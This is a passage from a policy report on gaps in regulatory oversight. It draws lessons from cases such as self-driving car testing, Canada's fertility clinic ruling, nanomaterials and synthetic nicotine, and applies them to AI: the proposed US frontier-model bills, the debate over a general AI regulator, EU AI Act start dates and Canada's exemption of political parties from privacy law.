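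Federal officials knew that nobody was checking the tests of self-driving cars. In September 2016 NHTSA proposed that developers submit a safety self-assessment and said it might later make this mandatory. Its new guidance a year later kept the assessments voluntary and did not require NHTSA to approve them. By the end of 2019 only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had obtained permits to test in California alone.

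Arizona had even fewer requirements. Under an executive order that the governor signed 17 days before the crash, companies testing cars with nobody inside had to send the state a written statement, but the state had no process for verifying it. Uber sent no statement because companies testing with a person on board did not have to.

This was only partly a jurisdictional gap. NHTSA could act on a safety defect in the car, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. But probably neither authority could have examined how Uber supervised its employees, which turned out to be one of the main problems. Neither was responsible for reviewing a test plan before the cars went out.

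In December 2019, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them (NTSB, 2019). It also recommended that Arizona require companies to apply, with a plan for managing risk, before any test. In November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had, and 21 states had no rules on testing.

NHTSA (2020) replied in March, and the reports stayed voluntary. In June 2021 the agency ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it relaxed that order in 2025. In January 2025 it proposed a national programme to review companies' safety evidence, which would also be voluntary. A 2021 Arizona statute still let companies test with a licensed driver on board without submitting a safety plan for approval.

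Pennsylvania changed more after the crash. Its officials told NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the testing guidance they published four months later. Permits there were also voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and the state asked each for more information before approving its application. These requests suggest that review turns up omissions, though no study had compared crash rates under the different state rules.

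In October 2023 a driverless car that the company Cruise was operating under a California permit dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Three weeks later the state suspended the company's permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. The permits gave the state a legal basis for demanding evidence and a penalty to apply, and an oversight body needs both before and after an accident.

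### A court ruling on fertility clinics

In 2004, eleven years after a royal commission recommended national rules, the Canadian Parliament passed the Assisted Human Reproduction Act. The act banned practices such as human cloning and payment for surrogacy, and set up a national licensing system for fertility clinics with a federal agency to run it. It seemed to settle who was responsible for regulating assisted reproduction.

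Quebec asked its Court of Appeal that same year to rule that much of the act interfered with provincial power over health care, and it won in 2008. The Supreme Court of Canada split in December 2010, with four judges voting to uphold all the disputed sections under Parliament's criminal law power and four voting to strike them all down. The ninth, Justice Thomas Cromwell, decided the result by ruling on each section separately. The ban on paying donors, the consent rules and some other sections survived, but the licensing of clinics and the system of donor records were struck down.

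Under the act, two people who thought they might share a donor could have asked the federal agency whether they were related. After the ruling, no federal body could keep the records needed to answer them.

In practice the ruling mostly ended a plan, since Ottawa had not written the licensing regulations in the six years after the act passed and the agency had never licensed a clinic. A map of oversight made in 2009 from the statute alone would have shown a federal body with full power over every clinic in the country. A careful map would have marked that power as disputed and not yet used.

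Quebec had already passed a law in 2009 that requires clinics to hold a licence from the health minister. None of the other nine provinces passed a comparable licensing law in the decade after the ruling. In Ontario, Alberta and British Columbia, the colleges that regulate doctors inspect or accredit clinics, mainly for surgical safety. Clinics also send treatment data to a voluntary national register, but people cannot use it to find out who their donor was.

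The federal government closed its agency after the 2012 budget and moved the remaining work to the health department. New federal rules on the safety of donated sperm and eggs took effect in 2020. Federal law still does not limit how many children one donor may have.

The ruling therefore had a different result from the meningitis outbreak. Anyone could see from the judgment which powers had gone back to the provinces, yet most provinces left the matter to their medical colleges. There had been no deaths to force a decision, and fertility treatment continued as before.

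### A review before any known harm

Nanomaterials are made of particles usually less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. A familiar substance can behave differently at that size, which makes it useful in products such as sunscreen but also raises doubts about whether old safety tests still apply. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering advised every relevant regulator to check whether its rules were adequate for these materials and to publish what it found.

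The UK government agreed to review how its laws covered nanotechnology, and in 2006 the regulators of workplaces, food and the environment published final or draft reviews. A Cardiff University team working for the trade ministry then examined the relevant law as a whole, from chemicals and consumer products to waste. The United States did no such overall review when it asked its agencies about their power over AI in 2020.

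The reviewers found that existing law generally covered nanomaterials, but that some details let them through:

- Companies had to notify the authorities of a new chemical only if they sold at least 10 kilograms a year, although a much smaller quantity could contain an enormous number of particles.
- A substance was "new" only if it was missing from a European list of older chemicals. Titanium dioxide was on the list, so making it in much smaller particles did not count as new.
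- A food company could use a smaller-particle version of an approved additive without seeking fresh approval.
- Regulators often had no practical way to measure the particles in air or water, so they could not have enforced a limit.

The EU, to which Britain then belonged, closed several of these gaps. Under a 2008 law, a change in particle size can require a new approval for a food additive. A 2009 law made cosmetics companies notify the European Commission of most nanomaterials and label them. From 2020, companies registering a chemical had to give separate information about its nano forms. But these registration rules, which had replaced the old notification system, apply only from one tonne a year per company, a much higher threshold than the one the British reviewers had criticised. France set up its own compulsory register in 2013, with a threshold of 100 grams.

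Britain first tried a voluntary scheme. From 2006 to 2008 the environment ministry asked companies and researchers for information about the nanomaterials they handled, and it received only about a dozen replies.

The planned reviews produced a clearer list of gaps than any of the other three cases did, because the reviewers weren't working through an emergency or a dispute over blame. But closing the gaps took between two and 14 years, and the weight threshold remains. Nobody knows how much harm the new rules prevented, because no one had shown any harm beforehand.

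### Warning signs to look for now

Some of the signs that preceded these events can be found today in the records of bodies that might oversee AI.

A complaint that a body refuses for lack of jurisdiction is the most direct evidence of a gap, because an official has applied the mandate to a real case. Canada's federal privacy commissioner includes such refusals in its complaint statistics, but the totals do not show which ones involved AI, so anyone listing gaps would have to ask what the complaints were about. Refusals from two different bodies about the same use, like those the Ontario warehouse worker would receive, are much stronger evidence than one.

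The historical cases give this sign little support, though. Massachusetts accepted the complaints about the pharmacy, then dismissed or overlooked them. Only people who worked at Uber could have complained about its supervision of employees.

Referrals between bodies are easier to trace. When the FDA left the pharmacy to the state board in 2003, each had a file showing that somebody was dealing with the problem. For an AI case, the list-maker should find out what the second body did and when, asking that body directly if the first does not know. A referral that ends in an inspection is a sign of a working system, while one with no recorded outcome may point to a gap or an unenforced rule.

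Auditors sometimes repeat a recommendation for years, as the GAO has done over credit unions' suppliers. The GAO had also looked at drug compounding long before the outbreak. *Prescription Drugs* (Heinrich, 2003) is its testimony on state and federal oversight of compounding to the Senate committee whose staff later investigated the deaths. Repetition shows that a problem is known and that somebody has declined to fix it. It does not prove the auditor right, because legislators may have rejected the proposal for good reasons, so the list-maker should read the objections as well.

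The four cases suggest a few further signs:

- Companies dispute a body's right to inspect them. The 11 warrants for compounders were a public record of uncertain power, as was Quebec's court case.
- A body postpones inspections until it has finished its guidance, as the FDA did in 2011.
- People treat registration as approval. An entry in the EU's planned AI database will show mainly what a provider has declared about its own system, and buyers could misread it as "FDA-registered" was misread.
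- A voluntary scheme attracts few of the organisations it was meant for, like the British request for information on nanomaterials and the American self-assessments for automated cars.

Each of these signs gives the list-maker a reason to fill in a particular row of the matrix first, but none of them proves by itself that a gap exists.

### What four cases cannot show

These cases are well documented because an event prompted people to write about them, so they cannot show how common gaps are or what share come to light. A gap that harms nobody usually leaves no record beyond a refused complaint. A rare exception is the survey in which an EU authority chose to ask regulators about crypto-assets.

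Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. After the outbreak, the FDA inspected 31 pharmacies it considered high-risk and recorded objections at 30 of them, but only one pharmacy had caused the outbreak. Someone reading the files in 2011 could have seen that the industry was badly overseen without knowing which company would kill people.

The warning signs have the same problem. Testing how well they predict gaps would require cases in which the signs appeared but oversight was sound, and nobody has collected those. Four cases from three countries with strong courts, auditors and a free press may also be a poor guide to places where inquiries are rare.

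Events like these tend to reveal harm that is easy to see. Health officials noticed the meningitis because the disease was so unusual, and police go to every fatal crash. Other harms can stay hidden for decades. Norman Barwin, a fertility doctor in Ottawa, inseminated patients with the wrong sperm, in some cases his own. Many families learned of it only when cheap DNA tests became available, and Ontario's medical college did not revoke his licence until 2019. A worker whose score is wrong has no similar test to reveal the error, so a search prompted only by outbreaks or crashes would probably miss her.

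## Choosing whether and how to close a gap

A legislature that learns of a gap may reasonably leave it open. A new rule costs money to obey and to enforce, and the people affected may already have a remedy under general law.

### Whether to act

*Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024), a paper from the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, sets out the questions in a sensible order. Officials first establish how people use the technology now or soon will. They then ask whether that use raises the risk of serious harm above what it would otherwise be, who can reduce the risk, and whether existing law already deals with it. If existing law falls short, they should clarify or amend it before writing new rules.

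Whether and how to close a gap depends largely on whether money can repair the harm. The Productivity Commission suggests that negligence or consumer law may be enough where a harm can be reversed and compensated. But courts compensate only people who can prove what happened. The Air Canada customer had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and recovered about $812 including interest and fees, whereas the warehouse worker in Ontario has no such record of her score.

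| AI use | Likely harm | Can money repair it? | Remedy in general law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring warehouse staff in Ontario | A lost bonus or job | Mostly | A claim over pay or dismissal, if she learns what the score did |
| Ranking applicants at a 14-person firm in Mississippi | A lost job offer | Partly | A lawsuit for intentional race discrimination |
| A charity's chatbot for people with eating disorders | Worse illness, possibly death | No | A negligence claim, after the injury |

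The chatbot probably affects far fewer people than workplace scoring does, but a legislature with time to address only one should choose the chatbot, because nobody can undo the harm it causes.

For harms that money can repair, the number of people affected matters more, and rough arithmetic helps. Suppose that 300,000 Ontario workers receive automated scores and that errors cost 2% of them a $500 bonus each year, so 6,000 people lose $3 million in total. Giving workers a right to see and contest their scores might correct half the errors, which would save them $1.5 million a year. The rule would be worth having if it cost 5,000 employers $200 a year each, or $1 million in total, but not if it cost them $400 each, or $2 million.

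Counting dismissals could reverse that result. If the same errors also led to 300 dismissals, at $10,000 each in lost wages, the rule would save a further $1.5 million. These figures are all invented, and nobody can replace them with real ones because no public body in Ontario may examine the scores. A gap can leave a legislature without the evidence it needs to decide whether to close it. The cheapest first step is often to give an existing body the power to ask questions and publish the answers.

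The Productivity Commission would also compare the software with what it replaced. It argues that officials should judge a self-driving car against a licensed human driver, since human drivers also cause deaths. That comparison is fair for deciding whether to restrict a technology, but it can mislead in a search for gaps, because the older method may have had the same gap. A supervisor with a clipboard might have misjudged the picker just as often, and the picker could not have complained to a privacy commissioner about the supervisor either. A rule on how employers score staff, by any method, would cover both cases, and the Productivity Commission prefers rules that don't depend on the technology.

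Its paper also recommends patience, because rules against speculative harms may miss the real ones or block useful products. That is good advice about uses nobody has built, but weaker advice about harms that cannot be undone. The paper explicitly excludes artificial general intelligence, so it gives little guidance on the catastrophic risks that the US Congress is now considering.

### What kind of gap it is

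The right remedy depends on why the law fails. In 2007 the Australian law professor Lyria Bennett Moses described four problems that new technology causes for existing law. It can enable conduct that needs its own rules, leave people unsure how old rules apply, make those rules cover too much or too little, or make them pointless.

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez adapted these categories in 2020 for a systematic review of academic writing on AI and US law, which he summarised in Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?* He found 50 existing or expected gaps.

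| Category | Gaps | Gutierrez's example | Who can usually fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 6 (12%) | Approving medical software that keeps learning after its approval | The agency, or the legislature |
| Obsolescence | 10 (20%) | California's insurance discount for safe drivers, once cars drive themselves | The legislature |
| Targeting | 13 (26%) | Colorado's drunk-driving law, applied to a passenger in a self-driving car | The legislature |
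| Uncertainty | 21 (42%) | Whether weapons already in the US arsenal count as "autonomous" | The agency, or a court |

Gutierrez concluded that governments can mostly adapt existing law, and that few if any of the 50 gaps require an overhaul of government.

He uses "gap" to mean much more than a lack of jurisdiction. California's insurance discount has a regulator, and the only problem is that the discount may stop rewarding good driving. The Ontario warehouse would be a targeting problem that he calls under-inclusion, where a rule misses a case it ought to cover. His targeting group also includes rules that cover too much, as in the Colorado example. The 26% therefore overstates how many uses escape a rule. The count also gives each gap the same weight, whether it affects a hundred people or ten million, and it reflects what academics had chosen to write about by 2020, before the public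 had chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Some later events support him. In December 2022 Congress added a section to an old statute that lets makers of medical devices ask the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, so that they need not apply again for each update. That one section dealt with much of the problem of learning software, which he had put in his "novelty" group.

Gutierrez's conclusion does not fit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, very well. He acknowledged that future uses of AI "may tell a different story". No older American statute clearly gave any agency the job of checking such a model before its release, and California, New York and Illinois each wrote a new law. Adapting old law also requires somebody to do it. When the White House asked agencies in 2020 what power they had over AI, the Stanford researchers found answers from only five of 41 agencies.

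### Dividing existing powers by agreement

The quickest way to close a gap is for existing bodies to agree on who handles what, since this needs no vote in a legislature. The United States tried this with genetic engineering in June 1986, when the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It divided engineered products among agencies under laws that Congress had written for other purposes. The reasoning was that risk depends on the product, not on how it is made, so the laws on pesticides, food and plant diseases should suffice.

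For example, with engineered maize that makes its own insecticide, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) checks whether the plant could harm other plants, the Environmental Protection Agency checks the insecticide, and the FDA deals with the food. Companies brought such crops to market in the 1990s without any new statute.

The weakness was in USDA's 1987 rules, which relied on the agency's power over plant pests, meaning organisms that damage plants. The rules covered developers who had used a pest to make a new plant. Most early developers had, usually *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that inserts its own DNA into plants.

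The lawn-care company Scotts developed two grasses that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate. USDA regulated the first, a creeping bentgrass, because some of its added DNA came from plant pests. Pollen from test fields in Oregon reached plants 21 kilometres away, and in 2007 Scotts agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty over its field trials. For the second, a Kentucky bluegrass, Scotts took DNA from other plants and fired it into the cells on tiny metal particles. In July 2011 USDA confirmed that its rules did not cover this grass. The agriculture secretary could only urge the company to talk to the farmers who might be affected.

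In a coverage matrix, USDA would score 2 for the bentgrass and 0 for the bluegrass, although the two posed much the same risk of spreading. The Environmental Protection Agency could regulate the weedkiller but not the grass, and the FDA had at most a voluntary review of the grass's safety as animal feed. USDA sent similar letters to the developers of many other plants and of a mushroom edited to brown more slowly.

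The White House updated the framework in January 2017 with a table of each agency's responsibilities and hypothetical products showing which agencies a developer would need to approach. The update is close to a coverage matrix, and it helped companies find the right office. But it did not change any agency's powers, so plants like the bluegrass stayed outside USDA's rules.

Since 2000, USDA had also had the power to regulate noxious weeds. It proposed using that power for engineered plants in 2008 and again in 2017, but withdrew both proposals. Its May 2020 rule instead based review on a plant's new trait, whatever the laboratory method. Under that rule, a new grass like the bluegrass would have needed a review. The rule also exempted plants whose small genetic changes conventional breeding could also have produced, and it let developers decide for themselves whether their plants qualified.

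Farming and environmental groups sued, and in December 2024 a federal judge in California struck down the whole rule because USDA had not adequately justified it. The ruling restored the plant pest test and reopened the gap, 38 years after the framework was issued.

American agencies have tried something similar with AI. In April 2023 the FTC, the EEOC, the Justice Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated jointly that their existing powers applied to automated systems. The statement helped anyone unsure whether discrimination law covers software, but it did nothing for applicants to the 14-person firm in Mississippi, because agencies can use only the powers that Congress gave them.

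### Widening a definition

If a use falls just outside a legal category, the legislature can widen the category. The US tobacco law of 2009 gave the FDA power over products "made or derived from tobacco", a phrase that seemed to cover all nicotine. In July 2020 the FDA told the company behind Puff Bar, a fruit-flavoured disposable e-cigarette, to take it off the market. Puff Bar returned in early 2021 with nicotine that the company said was made in a laboratory, not from tobacco. In that year's national survey, about a quarter of the high school students who used e-cigarettes named it as their usual brand.

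The FDA could have argued that synthetic nicotine was a drug, but a court might have disagreed. Congress settled the matter in March 2022 by adding a few words to a spending bill that extended the law to nicotine "from any source". The change took effect a month later, and companies had until mid-May to apply for permission to stay on sale. After mid-July, any product without permission was illegal. Companies applied for close to a million products, and the FDA turned most of them away at the first check because the applications lacked required material.

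This closed the jurisdictional gap about 13 months after Puff Bar's return, faster than in any of the earlier cases except crash reporting for automated cars, but sales continued. Puff Bar was still the most commonly named brand in the 2022 survey, and the FDA did not send it another warning until that October. Since then, other disposable brands, many of them Chinese, have replaced it. The FDA has authorised a few dozen e-cigarettes, while shops have sold thousands of unauthorised ones. The remaining problem is enforcement, which requires inspectors and customs officers.

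Within about two years, some companies had moved outside the new definition too, by selling e-cigarettes that contained a close chemical relative of nicotine, which they argued was not nicotine.

AI laws can be evaded in the same way. If Ontario passed a law on scoring workers by "machine learning", a vendor could replace its model with a fixed formula that gave almost the same scores. A definition based on what the system does to people, such as "ranks or scores employees", would be much harder to evade. Bill C-34 takes this approach when it defines chatbots by the relationship they can simulate. But a broad definition also covers a manager's spreadsheet, so its duties have to be light enough to be reasonable for someone using one.

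### A standing power over uncovered firms

Because legislators can't foresee every case, they can also let an oversight body bring firms under its supervision one at a time. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress gave the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) power to examine large banks and a few kinds of lender. The act also lets the CFPB supervise any other company that sells consumer financial products if the bureau has reasonable cause to decide, from complaints or other sources, that the company's conduct poses risks to consumers.

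The CFPB must first notify the company and let it respond. If the CFPB then issues an order, its examiners can inspect the company's records without suspecting any particular offence. After two years the company may ask the CFPB to end the supervision. The CFPB could already investigate these firms for suspected violations, so the reserve power filled a narrower gap than Ontario's. It added routine inspection, which can find problems that customers never notice.

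The CFPB wrote procedures for using the power in 2013 but then did not use it. In April 2022 its director, Rohit Chopra, announced that the agency would begin to do so. Some companies agreed to supervision. In February 2024 the CFPB published its first order against a company that had objected, World Acceptance, an instalment lender with more than a thousand branches. That December it published an order placing Google's payment business under supervision. Google sued the same day and argued that the CFPB was relying on a few complaints about a service Google had already closed.

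The CFPB withdrew the Google order in 2025, under the next administration. That August it proposed using the power only when a company's conduct was highly likely to cause significant harm to consumers. Congress had just cut the cap on the agency's funding by nearly half, and the agency's new leaders were trying to dismiss most of its staff. The power remained in the statute, so a later director could use it again.

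Whether a reserve power is used therefore depends on who runs the agency. In this case, about 12 years passed between the statute and the first serious use. This is still better than having no power, because starting again required only an announcement, while a new law might have taken years.

The CFPB can use its reserve power in response to complaints, and it runs a public database of complaints about financial companies, whether or not it supervises them. Canada's Bill C-34 gives the public no such channel for chatbot services below its user threshold. A legislature that gives an AI oversight body a reserve power should also let it receive complaints about firms it does not yet cover. The legislature could also require the body to publish each year which designations it considered and rejected, so that the public could at least see if the power was going unused.

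Other methods exist for particular gaps, such as a mandate that follows an activity across departments, like NSIRA's, or contract terms that give an examiner access to a supplier. But most of the political argument in 2026 has been about whether to create a new regulator for AI as a whole.

### Whether to create a general AI regulator

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue for a new agency by comparing US technology law to software with "technical debt". Programmers build up this debt when they take shortcuts to meet a deadline, and each later feature takes more work until somebody rebuilds the foundations. They argue that the US government has done the same by stretching laws it wrote for other industries to cover technology. AI depends on data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, markets that Congress never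 properly regulated. Ramzanali and Lenhart want an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection together.

They also object to how the executive branch acts in the meantime. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. An administration can act quickly this way, but it can also reverse itself quickly, and outsiders can't easily check its reasons.

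In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed another approach, a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The heads of OpenAI and Microsoft praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works, to the extent it does, because it enforces laws passed by Congress and because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI version without a public agency above it would have neither the laws nor the supervision. It would score 0 in a coverage matrix, like any other voluntary scheme, unless a statute gave it powers.

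The Productivity Commission prefers to rely on existing bodies. It calls many AI harms "old wine in new bottles", which privacy, consumer and discrimination law already cover. Businesses know those rules, and the same standard then applies whether a person or a machine causes the harm. If regulators cannot cope, it recommends that governments give them money and training before giving them new laws. One of its examples comes from a worry behind the EU's AI Act, that a company might use inaudible sounds to keep truck drivers at the wheel for too long. Australia already limits driving hours, so the Productivity Commission considers that use illegal there. The example is only partly convincing, because the limit would not stop a company from using the sounds on a tired driver still within his legal hours.

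R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* adds the practical objection that, because every industry uses AI, an agency with power over all its uses would regulate the whole economy and take over parts of dozens of other agencies. The institute, a think tank that favours limited government, also expects an industry-specific agency to end up serving the companies it regulates, especially if the leading firms help write its first rules.

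American courts can also make it hard for Congress to give an agency power over future AI risks. The Federalist Society's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law* describes the problem as something of a catch-22. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance, so a law that lists only the AI risks understood today may leave the agency unable to act on later ones. But a broad mandate may breach the *nondelegation doctrine*, which forbids Congress to hand over its lawmaking power without guidance. One suggested answer is a permanent committee of Congress with expert staff, which could update the law itself. The CFPB's reserve power avoids much of the difficulty because it covers one industry and comes with a test for its use.

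The law professor Zephyr Teachout writes in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies have asked for a regulator that deals only with AI, protection from state laws, and immunity from the antitrust law that stops competitors from colluding. She thinks these requests are all meant to free the companies from the law that binds everyone else, much as a 1996 statute freed internet platforms from most liability for what their users post. She argues that lawsuits already deter dangerous products, because investors will not pay for something that could bankrupt them, and that 50 state attorneys general are harder to capture than one federal agency. She would strengthen those tools and add safety laws.

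A leaked draft bill gives her some support. In October 2026 Politico published the draft, which Anthropic had been showing to legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that it was weaker than the leading House bill and would arguably make it harder than it is under current law to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Lawsuits can also protect people whom no agency protects. Since 2008 an Illinois law has let individuals sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without written consent. Many of the suits came from employees who had to clock in with a fingerprint, much as the supermarket staff in Ontario clock in with their faces. Lawsuits are a blunt tool, though. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it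 could owe $17 billion. The next year the legislature limited damages to one award per person. Lawsuits also work best against something people can see, such as a fingerprint scanner.

A general regulator would be a slow and expensive way to close most of these gaps. The Ontario warehouse and the 14-person firm in Mississippi are each excluded by a statute's limit on who it covers. A legislature can remove that limit with one amendment, and an experienced body already enforces the statute. Canada's Parliament probably could not create a regulator for every use, since the Supreme Court's ruling on fertility clinics shows how readily provinces can defend their jurisdiction. The argument for a new body is much stronger for the models themselves, because a fault in one model can affect thousands of products at once, and few existing regulators have the staff to test it or power over the company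 that made it.

### What the proposals in Congress would cover

The three main American proposals take that narrower approach. Each would create a regulator for frontier models in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of those models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison below follows Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Who evaluates the models | Approval before release |
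|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No, and no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Yes, through a licence |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government staff inside the companies | No licence, but the commerce secretary could block a release |

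The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. Most of this would start after 18 months, but the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once.

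The FRONTIER Act's July version shows in detail whom such a law would cover. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as California's. Duties then rise in steps according to the developer's finances over the previous 36 months:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and notify the regulator of serious safety incidents.
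- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, an independent organisation with access to internal records would judge continuously whether the company was controlling its risks.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the regulator raise these thresholds but not lower them. Closing gaps calls for the opposite power, because developers can build a dangerous model with less computing as training methods improve. Unlike the European Commission, the regulator would have no way to add such a model to those covered.

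The bill also covered only catastrophic risk, which it defined much as California does. A chatbot that harmed many users in separate conversations would probably not have qualified, because the definition required the harm to come from a single incident. The definition also excluded lawful activity of the federal government, so the regulator would have had little authority over the army's use of a frontier model.

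The proposals would change very few rows for the uses examined so far. All three regulate the developers of frontier models, so the warehouse's scoring software, the small firm's ranking tool and the credit unions' loan models would keep their current scores. The 12-person company with the companion app would gain no duties, though the developer that rents it a model would gain some, mainly over catastrophic risks. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might do more, since a model's unintended action can injure an outsider without causing a catastrophe.

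State law was the most disputed point. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. Its sponsors aimed the clause at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Act would have kept generally applicable law, protections for children and state rules on AI users, so Teachout's charge that a special regime would replace ordinary law applies only partly to this version.

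The clause could still have opened a new gap. California requires a safety framework from a developer that is above the computing threshold, earned $600 million last year and spent $900 million on AI over three years. The July bill would not have required one, because the developer spent less than $1 billion, and the bill might also have prevented California from requiring one.

In September a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Senate leaders for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. None of the three current proposals would displace stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". A federal minimum that states can exceed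 is the safer design for anyone mapping oversight, because a state body that scores 2 today would keep its score whatever the federal regulator does.

The proposals are a long way from becoming law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September and none had reached a vote of the full House. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, a month before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must also get past the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation. He sees this as a reason for Congress to write a modest law.

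## Checking that a gap has closed and stays closed

A new statute is weak evidence that a gap has closed. Canada's law on fertility clinics had been in place for six years when the Supreme Court struck down its licensing rules, and in that time the federal agency had never licensed a clinic. Five tests help to show whether an announced closure is real.

| Test | Evidence to look for | A case that failed it |
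|---|---|---|
| A named body | Its name in the statute or in a government order | An EU country that has not yet named an authority under the AI Act |
| Powers in force today | A start date that has passed, and any regulations the powers depend on | Canada's new complaints commission for border officers, still not in force 20 months after the law passed |
| Staff and budget | Filled posts, a budget line, enough members to make decisions | The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which lost its quorum in January 2025 |
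| A route for complaints | A way for the affected person to complain about the AI use itself | Ontario's monitoring rule, under which workers can complain only that they did not get a copy of the policy |
| A first case | A published investigation, inspection or order | The American power to supervise risky lenders, which went unused for more than a decade |

The gap is still open if no body has been named or its powers have not started, because nobody may lawfully examine the use. If a body has its powers and lacks only staff, a complaint route or a first case, the problem is an unenforced rule rather than a gap.

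A first case is the most convincing evidence that a gap has closed, even if it doesn't end in a penalty, because it can happen only if someone notices a problem, staff have time to look at it, and the company cannot refuse them entry. A body without a case after a year has not necessarily failed, since the use may be rare or companies may be obeying the rule. The list-maker can ask how many complaints the body has received. If it received 200 and investigated none, something is wrong. If it received none, people may not know that they can complain.

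### The date check

A cell in the coverage matrix scores 0 until the day its law applies, even if that date is certain. This is easy to get wrong because one law can have several dates. For Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the EU's AI Act, the law firm Cooley lists adoption of the final text on 29 June 2026, publication on 24 July and entry into force on 27 July. In EU law, "in force" means only that the text is valid. Each duty starts on its own date, so someone who scored the rules on managing workers from 27 July 2026 would be 16 months early.

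The same regulation bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, so a November matrix that gave national authorities a 2 for it was wrong at the time. That score became correct when the ban took effect, in any country whose authority was ready.

Besides the start date, each cell needs the date somebody last checked it. Checking is fairly easy in Canada, because the federal government's legislation website keeps superseded versions of each section with the dates they applied. The section on political parties' privacy policies has had two versions in 2026.

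### A gap that reopened

Neither the Privacy Act nor PIPEDA covers Canada's federal political parties. In 2019 three residents of British Columbia asked three federal parties what information the parties held about them and how they used it. The answers did not satisfy the residents, so they complained to the province's privacy commissioner. The parties replied that he had no jurisdiction over them.

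In 2022 the commissioner's office ruled that the provincial privacy law applied to federal parties. The B.C. Supreme Court upheld that ruling in *Liberal Party of Canada v. The Complainants* (2024). The issue was pre-emption, which Canadian courts call paramountcy. The judge considered whether the provincial law conflicted in practice with federal election law or frustrated a federal purpose, and found that the two laws could work together. Federal parties now had an outside examiner in one province, although they appealed.

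Before the appeal was decided, Parliament passed Bill C-4. Part 4 exempts federal parties, and anyone acting for them, from provincial and territorial privacy law. The bill became law on 12 March 2026, but the exemption applies retroactively from 31 May 2000. The new purpose clause in the Government of Canada's *Canada Elections Act* (2000) describes "a national, uniform, exclusive and complete regime" for parties' use of personal information. The clause seems to be a response to the judge, since it states a federal purpose that provincial law would now frustrate.

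In the Senate of Canada committee report *Privacy Issues Regarding Federal Political Parties under the Canada Elections Act* (2026), which sets out both sides, lawyers for the parties said that volunteers do most of a party's work and could not be expected to follow as many as 14 overlapping privacy laws. They also argued that voters should have the same rights wherever they live, and that rules on how federal parties talk to voters are in effect rules on federal elections, which fall under Parliament's authority.

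The committee agreed that one national regime would be better. Most of its members thought C-4 had not created one, because each party writes its own privacy policy and the act set almost no minimum for what the policy must promise. Caroline Simard, the Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces election law, testified that her office would have to become expert in 15 policies. A civil liberties lawyer added that provincial parties in British Columbia already campaign under the province's privacy law.

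The parties' argument is a good argument for a strong federal law, but it does not justify removing the provincial law before that federal law exists. The Senate tried to address this by adding a *sunset clause*, which would have ended the exemption after three years unless Parliament replaced it. The House of Commons rejected the clause on 12 March. In its motion, the government said that Parliament should decide the rules for federal parties, that every recognised party in the House supported the change, and that more privacy provisions were coming. The Senate accepted the rejection the same day.

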